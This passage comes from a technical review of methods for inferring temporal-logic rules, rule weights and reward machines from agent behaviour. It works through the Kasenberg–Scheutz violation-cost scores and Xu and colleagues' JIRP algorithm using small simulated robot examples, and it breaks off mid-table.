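Kasenberg and Scheutz credit the idea of penalizing skipped steps, or "weighted skipping", to earlier work on robot planning by Luis Reyes Castro, Jana Tumova, Morteza Lahijanian and others. That work dealt with finite traces in worlds where the outcome of each action is certain.

### Keep or suspend

The definition covers a single infinite trajectory. The comparison with random behaviour needs the expected cost of a policy, which can produce infinitely many trajectories. To calculate it, Kasenberg and Scheutz augment the product MDP, with its pairs $(s,q)$, by adding a choice to every step:

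- *keep*: the automaton reads the new state as usual, at no cost.
- *suspend*: the automaton does not read the new state and stays where it was, at a cost of 1.

When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it still reaches $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. The choice affects only the automaton, which moves to $\delta(q,\mathcal{L}(s'))$ under *keep* and remains in $q$ under *suspend*. $N$ is the set of steps on which the choice is *suspend*.

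In the inference problem, the observer uses the suspend choice to find the most lenient reading of what the coffee robot does. The method does not assume that the robot itself has this choice. The augmented product adds a dummy state before the start so that the choice is also available at step 0. SlimChance needs this because its start state already violates the formula.

Suspending can prevent a violation from registering but cannot undo one that has already registered. The automaton for (¬*office*) U *coffee* has three states: *waiting*, *satisfied* and *broken*. If it reads *office* while in *waiting* and the robot has no coffee, it moves to *broken* and stays there, whether or not later steps are suspended.

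The method calculates the cost of policies that choose the agent's actions based on the full pair $(s,q)$. In effect, the observer assumes that the demonstrator knew the candidate formula and kept track of its progress on it. Without this assumption, the observer could not recognise behaviour that depends on history. The choice between *keep* and *suspend* comes after the new state is known, because a sensible decision to overlook a step depends on what happens during it.

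### The cost of a policy

Write $V(s,q)$ for the expected cost that a policy $\pi$ will incur after it has reached the pair $(s,q)$. The method starts from a guess for each pair and then repeatedly applies a Bellman update, which recalculates each pair's value from the values of the pairs that can follow it:

$$V(s,q)\leftarrow\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s,q)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\min\big\{\,1+\gamma V(s',q),\;\;\gamma V(s',\delta(q,\mathcal{L}(s')))\,\big\}$$

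The sums average over the actions the policy might take and the states those actions might lead to. The first term in the minimum is the cost of suspending and the second is the cost of keeping, so the update always uses the lower cost. Once the values stop changing, they are the policy's violation cost.

As it stands, the optimal plan would be to keep every step and incur no penalty, even if the automaton ended up in *broken*. Kasenberg and Scheutz prevent this by finding all pairs from which no accepting end component is reachable and fixing their value at $1/(1-\gamma)$, the penalty for suspending every step for ever. The update never changes these values.

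The coffee world is small enough to do by hand. Take the formula (¬*office*) U *coffee*, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a robot that chooses uniformly at random among its available actions. Once the automaton is in *satisfied* the cost is 0, and in *broken* it is 10. That leaves three unknowns, the values $K$, $C$ and $O$ of being in the kitchen, corridor and office with empty hands while the automaton is in *waiting*:

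$$K=\tfrac13(0.9K)+\tfrac13(0.9C)+\tfrac13(0)$$
$$C=\tfrac13(0.9C)+\tfrac13(0.9K)+\tfrac13(1+0.9\,O)$$
$$O=\tfrac12(1+0.9\,O)+\tfrac12(0.9C)$$

In the kitchen, for example, the robot is equally likely to wait, walk to the corridor or pick up coffee, and it incurs no further cost once it picks up coffee. Each step on which the robot is in the office costs 1, because the observer has to suspend that step. The solution is roughly $K = 0.80$, $C = 1.86$ and $O = 2.43$. Suspending has the lower cost, at 1 + 0.9 × 2.43 = 3.19, compared with 0.9 × 10 = 9 for letting the automaton break. The random robot starts in the kitchen, which violates nothing, so its expected cost counted from before step 0 is 0.9 × 0.80, about 0.72.

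The fixed values do not catch every failure. Suppose a robot waits in the kitchen forever, and the candidate formula is F(*coffee* ∧ *office*). The robot never delivers anything, but it could at any moment, so it never enters a pair with a fixed value, and the update gives it a cost of 0. The update checks only that success remains possible. Kasenberg and Scheutz deal with a version of this problem in their planning paper, where a robot that takes only the lowest-cost actions may never visit a state that it has to visit infinitely often. They solve it by making the robot act at random with a small probability. The inference method has no counterpart to this, because its purpose is to evaluate a policy as it is.

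### Reading an observed trajectory

An observer sees finite trajectories but not the automaton's state, so for each candidate formula the observer has to work out which steps to keep and which to suspend. A trajectory with eleven states allows $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ combinations, and each further step doubles the number.

Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid listing every combination of choices by using dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by extending the best solutions to shorter ones. Their algorithm goes through the observed states in order. After each one, it records every automaton state that some combination of choices could have led to, along with the lowest cost of getting there. At the next observed state, it considers two options from each recorded automaton state. Staying there adds $\gamma^t$ to the cost, while following the automaton's transition adds nothing. If two branches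 end in the same automaton state, the algorithm keeps only the one with the lower cost. The number of entries therefore never exceeds the number of automaton states, however long the trajectory.

Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen without coffee, looks into the office, goes back to the kitchen and only then picks up a cup. For (¬*office*) U *coffee* and $\gamma = 0.9$, the algorithm records these lowest costs:

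| Step | Robot | *waiting* | *satisfied* | *broken* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kitchen, empty hands | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | corridor, empty hands | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | office, empty hands | 0.81 | – | 0 |
| 3 | corridor, empty hands | 0.81 | – | 0 |
| 4 | kitchen, empty hands | 0.81 | – | 0 |
| 5 | kitchen, coffee | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0 |

At step 2, the observer can either overlook the visit to the office for 0.81 or let the automaton break for nothing. At step 5, the robot has coffee, so the *waiting* branch moves to *satisfied* at no further cost. (It could also stay in *waiting* if the observer suspended step 5, but there is no reason to pay for that.)

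The algorithm first discards any final entry from which acceptance is unreachable, which in this example is *broken*. To each remaining entry, it adds an estimate of what will happen after the last observation. The estimate assumes that the demonstrator acts at random from then on, so the algorithm can reuse the values it has already calculated for the random policy. It then chooses the best entry, which here is *satisfied*, with a total of 0.81 + 0 = 0.81.

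Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that the assumption is probably false, since a demonstrator with a goal doesn't abandon it when the observer stops watching. They make the assumption anyway because supposing that the demonstrator keeps pursuing the candidate formula would artificially lower the formula's cost by counting unobserved steps as evidence for it.

### Scoring what happened

The state-based score uses only the states that the demonstrator passed through. For trajectories $\tau^1,\dots,\tau^m$, it adds up the costs from the dynamic programme and subtracts $m$ times the random policy's expected cost from the start:

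$$\mathrm{Obj}^S(\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Viol}^S_\phi(\tau^i)-m\,\mathrm{Viol}_\phi^{\mathrm{rand}}$$

A negative score means the formula fits the observed behaviour better than it fits random behaviour. The robot that looked into the office scores 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 for (¬*office*) U *coffee*, slightly worse than chance. A robot that picks up coffee straight away scores 0 − 0.72 = −0.72, and ten such trajectories together score −7.2. The formula "true" always scores 0 because no behaviour can violate it.

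F(*coffee* ∧ *office*) also scores 0, because a random robot eventually delivers coffee and the cost does not take delay into account. Even after watching a thousand direct deliveries, the observer would have no evidence that the robot aims to make them. The formula gets a useful score only in a world where a random agent may permanently lose the chance to succeed, for instance by running down its battery.

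The comparison is also slightly biased. The dynamic programme selects which steps to suspend using the whole observed trajectory, while the Bellman update selects them one at a time, without information about later steps. Under G(*coffee* → X *coffee*), whether to suspend a step on which the robot holds coffee depends on whether it later spills the coffee, so hindsight lowers the average penalty. Even trajectories from a robot acting at random can therefore have an average score below zero.

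### Scoring what the demonstrator chose

Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a more serious drawback of their state-based score, which is that a demonstrator may try its best to bring something about and fail through bad luck. Their action-based score is meant to judge a demonstrator by what it could expect from its choices.

1. For each trajectory, find the cheapest reading with the dynamic programme. This gives the automaton's state at every step.
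2. For each pair $(s,q)$ that occurs in these readings, collect the set of actions that the demonstrator took there.
3. Build a policy that chooses uniformly at random from that set. For pairs that never occur, it chooses uniformly from all the available actions.
4. Calculate this policy's violation cost with the Bellman update, and subtract the random policy's violation cost.

$$\mathrm{Obj}^A(\phi)=\mathrm{Viol}_\phi^{\mathrm{observed}}-\mathrm{Viol}_\phi^{\mathrm{rand}}$$

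The scoring method uses the trajectories only to identify the agent's choices. It derives the consequences of those choices from the transition probabilities, which the observer has to know in advance.

### SlimChance by hand

In SlimChance, the demonstrator produced three trajectories of ten actions each and chose *try* every time. It reached the good state only once, at step 1 of one trajectory.

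The automaton for G *good* stays in its start state as long as it reads *good*, and it breaks for good on reading anything else. By the definition of violation cost, the observer has to cut out every bad step and can leave every good one. The start state is bad, which costs 1. The demonstrator took only *try* in either state, so its reconstructed policy always tries, and each later step is bad with probability 0.99. The random policy tries half the time, so each later step is bad with probability 0.995:

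$$\mathrm{Viol}^{\mathrm{observed}}=1+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}0.99\,\gamma^t=1+0.99\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

$$\mathrm{Viol}^{\mathrm{rand}}=1+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}0.995\,\gamma^t=1+0.995\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

$$\mathrm{Obj}^A(\mathsf{G}\,good)=-0.005\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two costs are 99.01 and 99.505, so the score is −0.495. The score is a small difference between two large numbers, and it depends heavily on the discount factor. It would be −0.045 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about −5 with $\gamma = 0.999$.

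This is an illustration and not a reproduction of the published result. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not state the discount factor behind their score of −0.4623, but 0.99 is a reasonable guess. Their planning paper uses it, and another of their SlimChance figures, a state-based score of −0.3139852, equals $-3(1-0.99^{11})$ to all seven decimal places. If the guess is right, their program must differ from the definition somewhere.

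The Bellman update as printed does not give −0.4623 either. Unlike the definition, it adds no cost for the step on which the automaton breaks and starts the fixed cost of 100 one step later, for a total of 0.99 × 100 = 99. Suspending every step from then on would cost 100, so breaking the formula lowers the cost by 1. This difference is trivial in most worlds, but it matters in SlimChance, where good states are so rare that waiting for them lowers the expected cost by only 0.99, even for an agent that always tries. The update therefore lets the automaton break at once under both policies, so each policy costs 99 and the score is 0. The problem disappears if $\gamma$ is above about 0.995, or if the update never allows a *keep* that breaks the formula.

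The state-based score can also be worked out by hand. In a trajectory with no success, the observer has to cut out all eleven states, from step 0 to step 10, at a cost of 10.466. A random agent's expected cost over the same steps is 10.419, because it has a small chance of being in a good state at each step after the first. After step 10 the method assumes random behaviour in both cases, so the later costs cancel out. The score is +0.047, which means the demonstrator looks slightly worse than random. In the trajectory with one success, the cost is 0.99 lower and the score is −0.943.

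An agent that chose *notry* ten times would pass through exactly the same states as an unlucky demonstrator, so it gets the same state-based score. The action-based score separates them:

| One observed trajectory | State-based score of G *good* | Action-based score of G *good* |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tries, no success | +0.047 | −0.490 |
| Ten tries, success at step 1 | −0.943 | −0.495 |
| Ten times *notry* | +0.047 | +0.495 |

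(The action-based scores for the two trying agents differ slightly because the unlucky one never shows what it would do in the good state, so the method assumes that it acts at random there.)

By this calculation, the three actual trajectories have a total state-based score of −0.848, which favours G *good* only because of a single lucky step. All thirty tries would fail with probability $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.74, and the total would then be +0.142. The absurd formula G ⊥, where ⊥ is false in every state, would score better than the true goal in that case, because every agent violates it equally and it therefore scores 0. More data would help only slowly. For a demonstrator that always tries, the state-based score averages −0.047 per trajectory with a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the observer would need around forty trajectories before the expected average was one standard error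 below zero.

The action-based score avoids this dependence on luck, but it measures how much difference the demonstrator's choices make, not how strongly they indicate a preference. An agent acting at random would choose *try* thirty times in a row with probability less than one in a billion, so thirty tries are very strong evidence of a preference. Yet the score after thirty tries is almost the same as after one. If *try* succeeded half the time, the same thirty choices would score −24.75, although they would be no stronger evidence of a preference.

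It is also fragile, because step 2 of the calculation records which actions the demonstrator took but not how often. Suppose the demonstrator had once chosen *notry* by mistake in the bad state. The set of actions for that state would then contain both options, and the reconstructed policy would choose between them with equal probability. The score of G *good* would rise from −0.495 to −0.002, so one mistake in thirty choices would remove nearly all the evidence. Weighting each action by how often the demonstrator took it would preserve most of that evidence.

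## What did Kasenberg and Scheutz's method recover, and at what cost?

Both scores apply to one formula at a time, so the method also needs a way to generate candidates. Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming, which represents each formula as a tree of operators and propositions. Over many generations, it makes new formulas by swapping branches between two existing ones or replacing part of one at random. A standard algorithm called NSGA-II then selects which formulas to keep, favoring Pareto-efficient ones and a spread of trade-offs between fit and length.

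Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the search 20 times for each score in each of two small domains, using three ten-step demonstrations per domain. Each run kept a population of 100 formulas for 50 generations, so it scored about 5,000 formulas. They reported the formulas that were Pareto efficient in at least two runs.

They also restricted the search to formulas of the form G φ, so it could find standing rules and recurring goals, but not goals that the agent has to achieve only once. If a trace satisfies G φ, every later part of it does too. The simple goal of delivering coffee to the office at some point, F(*coffee* ∧ *office*), lacks this property because the trace may contain no second delivery after the first.

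### SlimChance

In SlimChance, where each try succeeds with probability 0.01, the demonstrator's true goal was G *good*. The searches returned these formulas:

| Score used | Formula | Length | Score | Runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based | G ⊥ | 2 | −0.3140 | 18 |
| State-based | G *good* | 2 | −0.3140 | 2 |
| Action-based | G *good* | 2 | −0.4623 | 20 |
| Action-based | G(*good* U X *good*) | 5 | −0.4939 | 5 |
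| Action-based | G(*good* ∨ X *good*) | 5 | −0.9400 | 5 |
| Action-based | G((X *good*) U *good*) | 5 | −0.9400 | 3 |
| Action-based | G((X *good*) ∨ *good*) | 5 | −0.9400 | 2 |

With the state-based score, 18 runs returned G ⊥, which no behaviour can satisfy, and 2 returned G *good*. The two formulas have the same length and the same published score to seven decimal places, so the split probably reflects how the software handled ties. By the definition of violation cost, G ⊥ should score 0 and G *good* below 0, so they should not have tied. The program seems to have departed from the definition here too.

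The action-based score kept G *good* in all 20 runs, but this was an easy test. Only a formula of the same length or shorter can eliminate G *good*, and with one proposition the only other formulas of length 2 are G ⊥ and G ⊤ (where ⊤ is true in every state). G *good* only had to score better than these two, which give no information about the demonstrator.

The longer formulas are more of a problem because the last three in the table score about twice as well as the true goal. All three mean that there are never two bad steps in a row. They score better because of how violation cost works. Each success saves the observer from cutting one step under G *good*, but it saves two under the weaker rule, because the observer can also keep a bad step next to it. An observer who went by fit alone would conclude that the demonstrator was trying to avoid consecutive bad steps, and the true goal stays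 in the list only because the method also prefers short formulas.

The table contains the same property three times because the search works on the wording of formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a method based partly on the formulas' meaning might be more efficient.

### CleaningWorld

The second domain, CleaningWorld, has 77 states and five actions. A robot vacuums a dirty room, and each unit of dirt it removes uses one unit of battery. It can recharge at a dock, but if its battery runs out it can never do anything again. The propositions are *roomClean*, *batteryDead* and one for each action, which is true if the robot has just taken that action.

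Kasenberg and Scheutz generated the behaviour from G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), which requires the robot to vacuum at every step until the room is clean. The room starts with five units of dirt and the robot with three units of battery. The robot vacuums twice, recharges, vacuums twice more and recharges again. The three demonstrations are identical because the environment is deterministic.

| Formula | Length | State-based score | Action-based score | Runs out of 20 (each score) |
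|---|---|---|---|---|
| G *roomClean* | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 | 20 |
| G F *roomClean* | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 | 20 |
| G((X *roomClean*) ∨ *vacuum*) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 | 2 |
| G((X *vacuum*) U *roomClean*), used to generate the behaviour | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 | 0 |

The genetic search found the generating formula under both scores, but the results never included it because G F *roomClean* ("the room is clean again and again, forever") is shorter and fits better on either score. The omission was due to the objectives, so a better search would not have helped.

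The demonstrations end with one unit of dirt left, so *roomClean* is false in all eleven observed states. The method can still favour formulas about a clean room because it uses the known transition probabilities to calculate what is likely to happen next. If the discount factor is 0.99, as seems likely for SlimChance, the state-based score of G *roomClean* implies that a robot acting at random has an expected cost of at least 80 (out of a maximum of 100) from the start, but no more than about 22 from the state in which the demonstrations end. The evidence for the formula is that the demonstrator has reached a state from which even a robot acting at random would probably finish cleaning the room.

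Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas, especially G *roomClean*, describe the behaviour better than the formula that generated it, because they are shorter and produce identical trajectories. This is reasonable for G *roomClean*, since every dirty step adds a penalty and only vacuuming removes dirt, so the robot has to vacuum as soon as its battery allows.

Under G F *roomClean*, a robot could sit in its dock for a thousand steps before it started cleaning and still have a violation cost of 0. This formula fits better than G *roomClean* on both scores, but it doesn't explain why the demonstrator starts work at once.

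The generating formula and G *roomClean* also make different predictions in other environments. If the robot had a mop that cleaned faster than the vacuum, G *roomClean* would favour the mop and the generating formula would not. In CleaningWorld vacuuming is the only way to clean, so no demonstration could show whether the demonstrator cares about vacuuming or only about the result. A similar question arises with human norms. *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, a 2023 paper by Arnold and Scheutz, drew attention to the "spirit" of a norm, which a rigid reading often misses.

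So G *roomClean* is a fair answer, but the experiment is little evidence that the method can recover a complicated rule, because a simple one was enough. Neither domain requires the agent to remember anything, although goals that depend on history were a main reason for inferring formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that reward functions could represent both tasks and that IRL would probably find them faster. They offer the examples to show that the approach is viable, not that it is superior.

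### Run time

On average, the action-based search took about 6 minutes in SlimChance and 9 hours 9 minutes in CleaningWorld, or between 6 and 7 seconds per formula. The state-based search took about 3 minutes in SlimChance and 5 hours 19 minutes in CleaningWorld.

Almost all of this work goes into calculating violation costs. One round of the Bellman update takes time $O(|S|^2|Q||U|)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the MDP, $|Q|$ the number of automaton states and $|U|$ the number of actions. A robot on a 100 × 100 grid has 10,000 states, about 130 times as many as CleaningWorld. If run time grew with the square of the number of states, the 9 hours would become more than 17 years. A program that took advantage of the robot only being able to move to neighbouring cells might take about 50 days.

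The number of possible formulas is the other obstacle. With CleaningWorld's seven propositions, the constants ⊤ and ⊥, and the usual operators, there are 4,977 formulas of the form G φ with at most five symbols. Scoring them all would have taken about as long as one run of the genetic search, and none of the formulas the paper reports is longer. There are 56,736 formulas with exactly six symbols, and each further symbol multiplies the number by roughly twelve. Kasenberg and Scheutz expect their search to find simple formulas that fit reasonably well, but to be less likely to find complex ones that fit better.

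Kasenberg and Scheutz also assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, that the demonstrator can see the full state, and that no other agents are present.

### A rule about consent

A year later, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, described a task that does require memory. A care robot should help a patient if and only if the patient's latest signal was consent, but the patient signals only occasionally and the state does not record earlier signals. They ran IRL 500 times, each time on 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. In every trial, the resulting policy chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps, which is about as good as tossing a coin.

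Kasenberg and colleagues did not run their own method on this task because they expected it to take a long time. The rule has 15 symbols, and with three propositions there are about 36 trillion formulas of that length of the form G φ. The experiment therefore confirms that a reward on this state cannot represent the rule, but it does not show that an observer could find the formula. They credit Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues with a more efficient search, but only for specifications that can be decided within a bounded number of steps.

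They did test the method on agents that had no rule to find. They gave each cell in a 4 × 4 grid a random reward and let a demonstrator maximise it. They then inferred formulas from its behaviour, using one proposition per cell, and had a second agent plan to satisfy those formulas. In many of the 50 trials, the second agent earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. This is probably because the best plan for most such rewards is to go to a good cell and stay there, which can be described using just G and the cell's name. Kasenberg and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour, whether or not it has any.

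### Inferring the weights of several rules

The 2017 method looks for a single rule, but people usually follow several, and these can conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner for such cases needs a weight for each rule. In one of its test scenarios, a robot finds broken glass. Vacuuming up the glass will damage the robot, but leaving it there will injure a person who walks in. A designer set the weights by hand, at 200 for avoiding damage and 40,000 for protecting people. The person enters with probability 0.125 per step, so leaving the glass for one step has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, where the 1 is for the dirty floor. The penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot vacuums.

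Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer the weights from behaviour instead. The observer already has the MDP, the demonstrations and a list of rules $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_N$ in LTL, and only the weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are unknown. For any guess at the weights, the method constructs a policy that favours actions with a low weighted violation cost:

$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Viol}_{\phi_i}(s,a)\Big)$$

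Here $s$ is a state of the product MDP and $\mathrm{Viol}_{\phi_i}(s,a)$ is the expected cost under rule $i$ of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally for the weighted set. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy prefer the best action more strongly. The method uses relative entropy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare this policy with one reconstructed from the demonstrations. It then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the difference, keeping them non-negative and summing to 1.

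The test used a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The top-left cell is good, and the cell between it and the start is bad. The true rules are G *goodCell*, with weight $w_1$, and G ¬*badCell*, with weight $w_2$. Kasenberg and Scheutz added the opposite rules, G ¬*goodCell* and G *badCell*, as distractions, which the demonstrator did not follow.

| Demonstrator's behaviour | Range of $w_2/w_1$ that produces it | True $w_1, w_2$ | Recovered weights (true rules; distractions) |
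|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332; 0, 0 |
| Goes round through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673; 0.002, 0 |
| Goes round by the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898; 0, 0.019 |
| Ignores the good cell | above 14 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934; 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly. They are not the true weights, and Kasenberg and Scheutz did not expect them to be. In the first row, the demonstrator weights both rules equally, but the recovered weights make one twice as important as the other. Any ratio below 1.82 leads to the same route, so the ratio can't be determined more precisely from these demonstrations.

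In the last row, the recovered weights imply that the demonstrator slightly prefers to avoid the good cell, when it actually slightly prefers to be there. The resulting policy is wrong in some states. Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute the error to their choice of $\beta$, but a demonstrator that never heads for the good cell also gives the observer little evidence that it values that cell.

This work removes the assumption of a single rule, but someone must supply the candidate rules. The method's run time is exponential in the number of rules, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes it impractical on real systems. With 20 rules, there are over a million combinations of *keep* and *suspend* at each step. In a 2018 summary of his doctoral research, Kasenberg left learning the rules and their weights together to future work.

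### From inferring rules to explaining them

The group then turned to agents that explain rules they already have. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built a system that translates temporal formulas into English and answers questions about an agent's choices. In their example, a robot in a shop can afford only one of the two things its user wants. When asked why it didn't leave with both, it replies that this would have required breaking the more important rule against stealing.

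They showed transcripts of such conversations to 89 people. Some read the system's translations, and others read explanations that had the same content but rendered the formulas almost word for word, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". People who read the translations found the robot easier to understand, felt they better understood how it made decisions, and trusted it more. This qualifies Arnold and colleagues' argument that people can read and correct formulas, since even a short formula needed careful translation. The translator handles only formulas with a single G or F applied to a simple combination of facts. The study also did not compare formulas with reward functions.

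A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), describes how a user can add or remove a rule by telling the agent in ordinary language. This makes an agent's explicit rules easier to correct, wherever they came from.

The other limits of the 2017 method remained in this later work. The 2019 explanation system also requires each action to have only one possible outcome, which the 2017 method did not. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) still describes its planner as impractical for nontrivial domains and lists unknown transition probabilities among the unsolved problems.

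## How do Xu and colleagues infer a task's reward machine during learning?

Kasenberg and Scheutz's observer watches another agent, knows the transition probabilities and never sees a reward. The learner in Xu, Gavran and colleagues' *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead explores for itself, without knowing the transition probabilities. It receives a reward after every move and has to work out what rule the rewards follow.

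The inferred reward machine therefore describes a task someone has set, and it describes the learner's own aim only to the extent that the learner comes to pursue that task. An observer could apply the inference step to another agent's trajectories only if the record included the rewards the agent received.

### A reward machine for "coffee, then office"

A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that outputs a numerical reward for each move the robot makes. Its input is the set $\ell$ of propositions that the move made true. Besides the usual transition function $\delta(v,\ell)$, where $v$ is the machine's current state, it has an output function $\sigma(v,\ell)$ that gives the reward.

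Suppose the robot whose flask fills up in the kitchen gets a reward of 1 the first time it brings coffee to the office. The reward machine for this task has the same three states as the automaton for F(*kitchen* ∧ F *office*):

| Machine state | Reads *kitchen* | Reads *office* | Reads neither (corridor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *empty* (start) | go to *filled*, output 0 | stay, output 0 | stay, output 0 |
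| *filled* | stay, output 0 | go to *done*, output 1 | stay, output 0 |
| *done* | stay, output 0 | stay, output 0 | stay, output 0 |

### Acting on a guess

If the learner already has the right reward machine, it can use a version of q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value $q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value is the discounted reward that the learner can expect from then on. The version for reward machines keeps a separate table of values $q^v$ for each machine state $v$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ that earns reward $r$ and takes the machine from $v$ to $v'$, it makes the update

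$$q^{v}(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,q^{v}(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}q^{v'}(s',a')\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value, and now and then a random one.

The learner uses each move to update the tables for all the machine states. Suppose the robot walks from the corridor into the office with an empty flask. It earns nothing, so the learner updates $q^{\textit{empty}}$ with a reward of 0. Under the reward machine, the same move with a full flask would have earned 1, so the learner also updates $q^{\textit{filled}}$ with that reward, although the robot has not yet been to the kitchen.

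Xu and colleagues' algorithm, JIRP, does this with a guess in place of the right machine:

1. Start with any hypothesis, such as a one-state machine that always outputs 0.
2. Run an episode of fixed length, choosing actions and updating values as above. The reward for the current machine state comes from the environment, and the rewards for the other states come from the hypothesis.
3. Run the hypothesis on the episode's propositions and compare its outputs with the rewards received. If they agree, return to step 2.
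4. If they differ, add the episode to a list of counterexamples. Then find a smallest reward machine that reproduces the rewards in every episode on the list.
5. Reset the values and return to step 2 with the new machine.

Step 4 is the hard part because deciding whether some machine with at most $k$ states fits a given list is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Xu and colleagues translate the question into a formula of propositional logic that can be made true exactly when a machine with $k$ states fits. They then use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make the formula true. They start with $k=1$ and add one state at a time until the solver finds such values, which they use to construct the machine.

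### Three contradictions

Suppose each episode lasts five moves and the flask robot starts in the corridor. A dash stands for a move that ends in the corridor.

| Episode | Propositions after each move | Rewards received | Outputs of the current hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *office*, –, *kitchen*, –, *office* | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | *office*, *office*, *office*, –, *office* | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
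| 3 | *kitchen*, –, *office*, *office*, *office* | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The first episode contradicts the hypothesis that every reward is 0. No other one-state machine fits either, because it would have to output both 0 and 1 on reading *office*. Several two-state machines fit, and the solver does not favor the sensible ones. Suppose it returns a machine that outputs 1 for every step in the office except the first.

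The robot acts on this hypothesis and waits in the office but gets no reward. This second episode rules the hypothesis out. A two-state machine can now fit both episodes only if the reward in the first depends on the robot having been to the kitchen. The episodes don't show what happens after a delivery. Suppose the solver now picks a machine that outputs 1 for every step in the office after a visit to the kitchen.

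In the third episode, the robot fetches coffee, goes to the office and stays there, but only its first step in the office earns a reward. Two states are still enough for the new machine, which returns to its start state after each delivery and so rewards one delivery per trip to the kitchen.

That is still wrong, since the task rewards only the first delivery. A robot with five moves can't find this out, because it needs seven to deliver coffee, return to the kitchen and deliver again. With seven-move episodes, the robot would see that the second delivery earns nothing. No two-state machine fits all four episodes, so the solver would have to add a third state.

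### When the guesses converge

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows without limit. They assume that some reward machine over the given propositions produces the rewards and that step 4 always finds a smallest consistent machine. They also need each episode to last at least

$$2^{|\mathcal{M}|+1}(|\mathcal{A}|+1)-1$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of states in the MDP and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number in the true reward machine.

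In the proof, the true machine fits every list of counterexamples, so a smallest consistent machine is never larger than the true one. JIRP also never returns to a rejected hypothesis, because the episode that contradicted it stays on the list. If the rewards come from a finite set, there are only finitely many machines up to the size of the true one, so JIRP must eventually stop changing its hypothesis. Xu and colleagues show that if the final machine were wrong about some possible episode, it would also be wrong about one no longer than the bound above. The learner's random actions eventually produce every possible episode of that length, so JIRP would find a counterexample and replace the machine.

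Episodes as long as the bound are sufficient but far from necessary. For the flask robot, the bound is $2^4 \times 4 - 1 = 63$ steps, but seven were enough to expose the last error. For an office with 108 cells and the same three-state task, the bound is about $2.6\times10^{33}$ steps. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in an office of that size, so their theorem doesn't cover that experiment.

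To make the method practical, JIRP waits for a batch of episodes before it looks for a new machine, so it calls the solver less often. It also keeps some of the values that step 5 would discard, by copying them from states in the old machine to equivalent states in the new one. Two states are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible continuation, which means their optimal values are equal. In the example, the second and third hypotheses both have a state in which every step in the office earns 1, so the robot can keep what it learned there.

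The third change replaces the SAT solver with a faster heuristic. It starts with a tree with a separate state for every beginning of a recorded episode, then merges states wherever the result still reproduces the recorded rewards. The resulting machine always fits the recorded episodes but may not be the smallest that does, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds.

All versions of JIRP assume that the learner reads propositions and rewards correctly. One misread reward would add a false counterexample to the list, and the algorithm would not remove it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) is an attempt to deal with noise.

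### Cars, coffee and bridges

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP with all three changes, including the heuristic, in three simulated domains. In the first, a car has to drive across a residential area. On ordinary roads it must stop for exactly one time step at each intersection, and on priority roads it must not stop. The car's position doesn't show whether it has already stopped, so the task needs memory. The second domain is an office, with tasks such as fetching and delivering coffee. The third is a grid based on the game Minecraft, where the agent collects materials in a set order to make things such as a bow or a bridge.

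They compared JIRP with two baselines. One was q-learning with a memory that records which propositions have been true so far. The other was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one controller chooses which proposition to make true next and others choose the moves.

| Domain | Steps per episode | JIRP reached optimal policies within | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
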